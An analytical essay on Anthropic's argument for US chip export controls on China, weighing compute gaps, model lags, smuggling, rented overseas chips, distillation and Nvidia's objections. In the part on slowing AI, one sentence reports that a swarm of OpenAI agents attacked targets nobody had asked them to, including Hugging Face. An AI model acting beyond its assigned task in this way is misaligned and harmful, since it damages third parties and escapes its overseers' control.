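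Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. It is a sensible measure because developers can make up for worse chips, to a point, by using more of them, as a guest explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The fall from 4% to 2% only requires Nvidia's output to grow twice as fast as Huawei's, so Huawei may still make as much as before. The figures also overstate the gap between the countries, because China has other chipmakers and many Nvidia chips. Another study in the paper estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened the controls, and Parrack put the ratio at about nine in October 2026.

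The paper does not explain how a lead in compute becomes a lead in months, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. If a Chinese lab has one eleventh of an American lab's compute and learns of every new efficiency at once, it can match today's best American model when training such a model takes one eleventh of the compute. If efficiency improves 4x a year, the rate Amodei gives, this takes 21 months. If the lab's compute also triples every year, as Epoch AI found at Chinese labs, it takes just under 12 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore roughly consistent with an elevenfold advantage in compute.

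But no single American lab has that advantage, because several of them share the country's chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. With that ratio, the same calculation gives a lead of 6 to 11 months, which is close to the actual lead. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed this close through talent, loopholes and distillation. All of these may have helped, but the number of chips per lab might explain most of why the lead is so small. Controls would have to widen the compute gap between individual labs to produce the lead that Anthropic forecasts.

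Anthropic could reply that efficiency gains will not spread immediately. In 2025 Amodei treated falling costs as a trend that everyone shared. The 2028 paper instead calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Researchers find these improvements by running experiments, which takes chips, and AI models increasingly do the research, which takes more chips. In his Senate testimony of December 2025, Chhabra said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". If Anthropic is right, China's shortage of compute will eventually cause it to lag in other areas too.

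More compute speeds up research, but with diminishing returns. Parrack thinks that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster. At that rate, a Chinese lab would fall almost 11 months further behind every year if American labs could keep their discoveries secret. If the discoveries leak, faster progress helps the lab that is behind, because the methods it needs to get by with less compute arrive sooner. A lasting lead therefore depends heavily on secrecy, which chip controls do little to protect. This is a good reason for Anthropic to worry about distillation as well as chips. But the company argues that tighter chip controls could significantly impair distillation too, since a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to do it effectively.

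Anthropic also became more careful about what a lead would achieve. In January 2025 Amodei wrote of a "durable advantage" and a "commanding and long-lasting lead". The 2028 paper describes a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI, which neither side wins for good. But it still predicts that leads will compound, and it calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity", so the change is partly one of tone. The change does make the policy more demanding, because America would have to keep renewing its lead.

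In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The best case in the 2028 paper is a lead of only two years, but his comparison could still apply if progress is speeding up, since more would then happen in two years.

### Spending the lead on safety

Anthropic also wants a lead because it would leave time for caution. The 2028 paper argues that in a close race companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that with a two-year lead, America could spend six months on making AI safe.

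In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he called chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and he expected those years to be the critical ones. Denying China chips would therefore give democracies time to build AI more carefully and still finish first.

However, Amodei did not think they could slow down much. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei considered stopping or slowing AI fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on. Eight months later, he proposed slowing it. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei's essay narrowed the range of actions people would consider.

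In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

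Amodei would have democracies slow AI development only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). In his essay, he therefore calls for measures to increase that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists requests Anthropic has made before on chips, chipmaking equipment, smuggling and remote access. Amodei believes that such measures, done well, would widen the lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

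Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but by his own rule, American companies with a lead of several months cannot slow down by that much. Such a slowdown would use up even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, whereas in the ChinaTalk interview he had proposed using only a quarter of the lead. Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, therefore have a point if America's only advantage is its lead in models.

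Parrack argues that an American lab could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. On this view, America can slow down without falling behind as long as it keeps its advantage in compute. This is probably the best argument for combining a slowdown with export controls, but a slowdown that depends on that advantage is riskier if the controls fail.

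### Does faster progress answer the critics?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to three assumptions in the 2028 paper: that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, that it will spread quickly, and that there are only two possible futures. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread a new technology throughout their economies, not always the ones that invented it. This spread took decades.

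The events of 2026 have badly weakened the first objection. Others besides Amodei see progress speeding up. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, also describes researchers using their models to build better ones faster and faster.

Anthropic's case only partly answers Ding's point about diffusion. Software can spread very fast. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. Anthropic expects armies to put new capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". But as Bauschard points out, a drone also needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and a higher benchmark score provides none of these. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI more quickly. It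 can fairly add that adoption also takes chips, since every user needs compute.

Faster progress doesn't answer the third objection. Anthropic's paper describes one future in which America tightens the controls and gets a long lead, and another in which it doesn't and China almost catches up. The paper leaves out the possibility that China almost catches up even if America tightens the controls, by copying models or finding its own efficiencies. A policymaker would want to know how likely that is, because America would then accept the policy's drawbacks for little benefit.

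Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, objects to the race itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), a reply to Amodei's entente strategy, he argued that researchers were closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. He wanted America and China each to set safety standards that would stop their own companies from building such a system, and he thought both governments would want these standards out of self-interest.

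Anthropic answers that careful developers can control the technology if they have enough time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Tegmark's objection gets stronger as progress speeds up, because control then has to improve faster too. Amodei accepted much of this in September when he warned that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand it. Chip controls can slow a Chinese competitor, but the resulting lead doesn't make an American lab safer if the lab uses it to go faster.

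Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to widen America's lead over China. China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

Anthropic replies in the 2028 paper that talks on safety are most promising when America is far ahead, because it then has more influence. This makes some sense, and rivals can cooperate on dangers they share. In November Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which America and China can report AI incidents to each other. The two countries agreed on it while American chip controls were in force, so controls don't rule out every kind of cooperation.

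A joint slowdown is much harder to agree on than a hotline. If both countries slowed equally, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", so America could not offer China chips in return. He has said he would support a complete pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). A growing American lead could also make Beijing more dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI development, before the lead became permanent.

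Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position could still change if Chinese companies begin to see catastrophic risks in their own models. Each government would then need a way to check that the other was keeping its word, and the science of doing that is still at a very early stage.

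## Have the controls worked, and whose interest do they serve?

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei made three predictions that can now be checked. He expected that only a few companies would still be able to make good reasoning models, that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon", and that the compute gap between DeepSeek and the big American labs would "grow greatly". The first was wrong, and the second has largely held. The third has held for the chips Chinese companies own, but much less clearly for the chips they use.

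Spending on reinforcement learning rose, as Amodei expected, but the number of companies with good models did not fall. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and open-weight models held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading models. Amodei's prediction could still hold if "good" meant "best", since the top models were still closed. Otherwise it failed, for a reason that follows from his own scaling argument. If the cost of a given quality falls 4x a year, a company that reaches that quality later pays less than the leader did.

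### Owned chips and rented chips

Epoch AI's research supports the figure Anthropic cites, that Huawei's computing output in 2026 is 4% of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Huawei makes fewer chips, and each one is weaker. Its Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's B300 has about 2.5 times that of the H100.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease, with Nvidia going from 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3x to 9x over the same period. Multiplying 11 by 9 puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2028 at about 1% of Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% even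 if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory.

Amodei's prediction about Chinese chips therefore looks right for training but is already weaker for inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. In April 2025 Anthropic had cited DeepSeek's reported view that "it would be years" before Chinese hardware and software offered a viable alternative, but they did so for running at least one model in about twenty months.

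The most detailed look at a Chinese data centre comes from satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) studied in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out one zone that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips the buildings probably held, allowing four months between sale and installation.

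Cottier and Bye estimated that the Horinger site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

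In January 2025 Amodei thought DeepSeek's whole fleet was a half to a third the size of xAI's original Colossus cluster. By comparison, a fourteenfold difference looks like the widening he expected. But Chinese labs also use many chips abroad. Citing the South China Morning Post, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) put China's remote use of foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and exceeds the combined power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, which equals roughly 690,000 H100s. The 2027 figure would have brought China close to the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to deny it, without any smuggling. The forecast predates the November rule on remote access.

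The gap between individual labs has changed less. Amodei put it at two or three times in January 2025, and Parrack put it at 3.5 times in October 2026. Both estimates are rough, so the difference could be noise. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew fivefold a year in America and threefold in China. At those rates, the gap would widen by two thirds every year, and a gap of two or three times in January 2025 would have reached five to seven times by October 2026. The comparison is loose, because Epoch estimated the compute used to train individual models, some of it speculatively, while Amodei and Parrack estimated what whole companies had. Still, it gives no sign that Chinese labs fell behind as fast as Epoch's growth rates would imply.

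### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the weights became public. This gap is a fair proxy for China's position because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

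| Model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | Summer 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

By 3 December the lag for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so America's real lead may be longer. But the lead may also be shorter, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before its weights came out, according to The Next Web. And Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun keeping their best models proprietary, and a comparison of open weights would leave those models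 out.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Barry put the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this projection extends a short trend a long way, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

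Chinese models were already a few months behind American ones when DeepSeek's R1 came out, and the lag has not clearly grown or shrunk since. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while America kept far more total compute. They did not quite match, but they stayed close despite the difference in chips. Because progress has sped up, the same lag can now mean a larger difference in ability.

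### Baby bumps and servers

Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was poor. Its April 2025 comment described smugglers hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing graphics chips alongside live lobsters. According to the title of the article Anthropic cited for the baby bumps, a woman was carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary computer processors, not AI chips.

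The comment then described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, or one hundredth of the $23,500 that Anthropic's figures imply for an H100, so the chips were almost certainly not AI accelerators.

An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters. The spokesperson added that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. Nvidia was right to mock these stories, but the same passage of Anthropic's comment included stronger examples. Prosecutors in Singapore had alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic said were meant for DeepSeek. The Information had reported on several smuggling operations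 that regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

The later charges in the Supermicro case, which involve $2.5 billion worth of servers, are a better answer to Nvidia's point about size, though they are still only allegations. Heavy equipment can travel as ordinary freight if the paperwork names the wrong customer. At $23,500 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 106,000 H100s, more than the whole of Horinger. The true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

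Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more than smuggling them. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. According to reporting by The Information, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these played a vital role in training Kimi K3. Parekh calls this route "legal by design". The government now seems less sure. Morrison Foerster says the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the past legal status of such arrangements.

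The rule's threshold for "significant" compute equals roughly 760 H100s, so the rule should catch any serious training run. Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Kimi K3 therefore shows what a skilled Chinese lab can do with Nvidia chips, but is little evidence of what it could do without them.

### What keeps the gap small?

A critic can argue that the controls have failed because Chinese models are only months behind, while Anthropic can argue that those models would be level without the controls. The small gap is consistent with both arguments, because smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation, skill and legal chip purchases could each explain it. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI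 chips to China* (2026). At the price of an H100, that is up to 100,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without saying why.

The best evidence that distillation matters comes from DeepSeek. Parekh, citing The Information, reports that in October DeepSeek's researchers put the gap at three to six months and thought it could reach nine if American labs shut off distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by at least three months. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on American models in an internal discussion, though the account is second-hand.

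Skill matters too. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips and also designs its own, yet its Ergo model was much further behind the frontier than either Kimi model. Amazon may not have released its best work, but Ergo at least shows that having plenty of chips does not guarantee a model near the frontier.

Anthropic's paper calls the controls "incredibly successful" and China's evasion of them "an open secret". Both can be true if the controls made compute scarce and expensive without cutting it off. But if a large American lead counts as success and a small one as proof of loopholes, no lead could count against the policy. The paper's forecast that America's lead should grow to 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes and stops distillation is more useful, because it could turn out to be wrong. DeepSeek's estimate of nine months is below that range, but it covered only distillation and predates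 the rule on rented chips.

The timing of the crackdowns offers a rough test. The United States acted against smuggling in late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, and existing data centres that serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If rented chips mostly explain why Chinese models are so close behind, models trained after February should fall further behind, and Moonshot's should fall further than those of labs with chips in China. If distillation is the main reason, the gap should start growing sooner, even for labs with plenty of chips. If Chinese labs are simply very good, the gap should stay about the same.

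In practice the effects will overlap, and Huawei's output and the pace of American research will change in the meantime. Separating the effects properly would require records of which chips trained each model, where and for how long. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, requiring cloud companies to identify their clients. The American labs also have useful data. Chinese researchers say that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models leave a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text. If so, the labs could look for it in Chinese models and publish what they find.

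### Do the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia's broader objection is that America is giving up a huge market. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November and returned later that month, said in April that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". The strongest version of this argument is that a ban drives Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Their money helps pay for Huawei's next chip, and their engineers help find faults in its software.

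Chinese developers seem to have adapted because they had to. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected developers to choose Western chips whenever they could get them. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek kept working with Huawei anyway, and now serves customers on Huawei's chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

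Anthropic answers that Beijing was already paying for a domestic chip industry. Beijing did launch its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years before the controls, but money for factories doesn't create willing customers, and Huawei had trouble winning customers while Nvidia's best chips were on sale. Anthropic's reply therefore doesn't refute Nvidia's argument on this point.

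The argument has since weakened further because Nvidia can't keep a market that China's own government is closing. Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to New York Times reporting that Parekh cites.

The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Any resulting slowdown in Huawei's growth would not make up for that within the few years that Anthropic considers decisive. Someone who expects the contest to last decades could reasonably worry more about Huawei.

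The controls also expose the US to harm outside AI, because China can retaliate. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of critical materials.

### Who gains from the controls?

Anthropic has clear commercial reasons to support the controls. Chinese labs sell cheaper alternatives to its models. In September 2026 Mozilla listed an open model that scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Chips are also scarce, as Anthropic stressed in its 2025 comment, so an American lab might get a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's main product.

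Critics in China and the United States have accused Anthropic of acting in its own interest. People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attributed Amodei's proposed curbs to commercial interests in an article that quoted Xiang and other Chinese commentators. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. Sacks was talking about AI regulation in general, but the same suspicion applies to chips.

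Opponents of the controls have interests too. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from China in one quarter, after Huang had lobbied for months to allow the sales. The US government gets a share of the revenue from H200 sales, so it profits from relaxing its own rule. The Chinese Communist Party wants the chips, or at least wants the US to stop withholding them.

Anthropic gave up revenue when it banned Chinese-owned companies from using its services in September 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was a few per cent of its annual revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion. The sacrifice is real, but the figure is Anthropic's own, and some of those customers might have been copying its models. Anthropic has also publicly opposed Nvidia, an investor in the company and a supplier of chips it needs.

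These interests are a good reason to check each side's evidence. They may help explain why Anthropic used such weak smuggling stories and why Nvidia talked about lobsters rather than the Singapore servers. But they aren't evidence of how many chips are in Horinger or where Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake when it mocked the baby bump story, but its criticism was correct.
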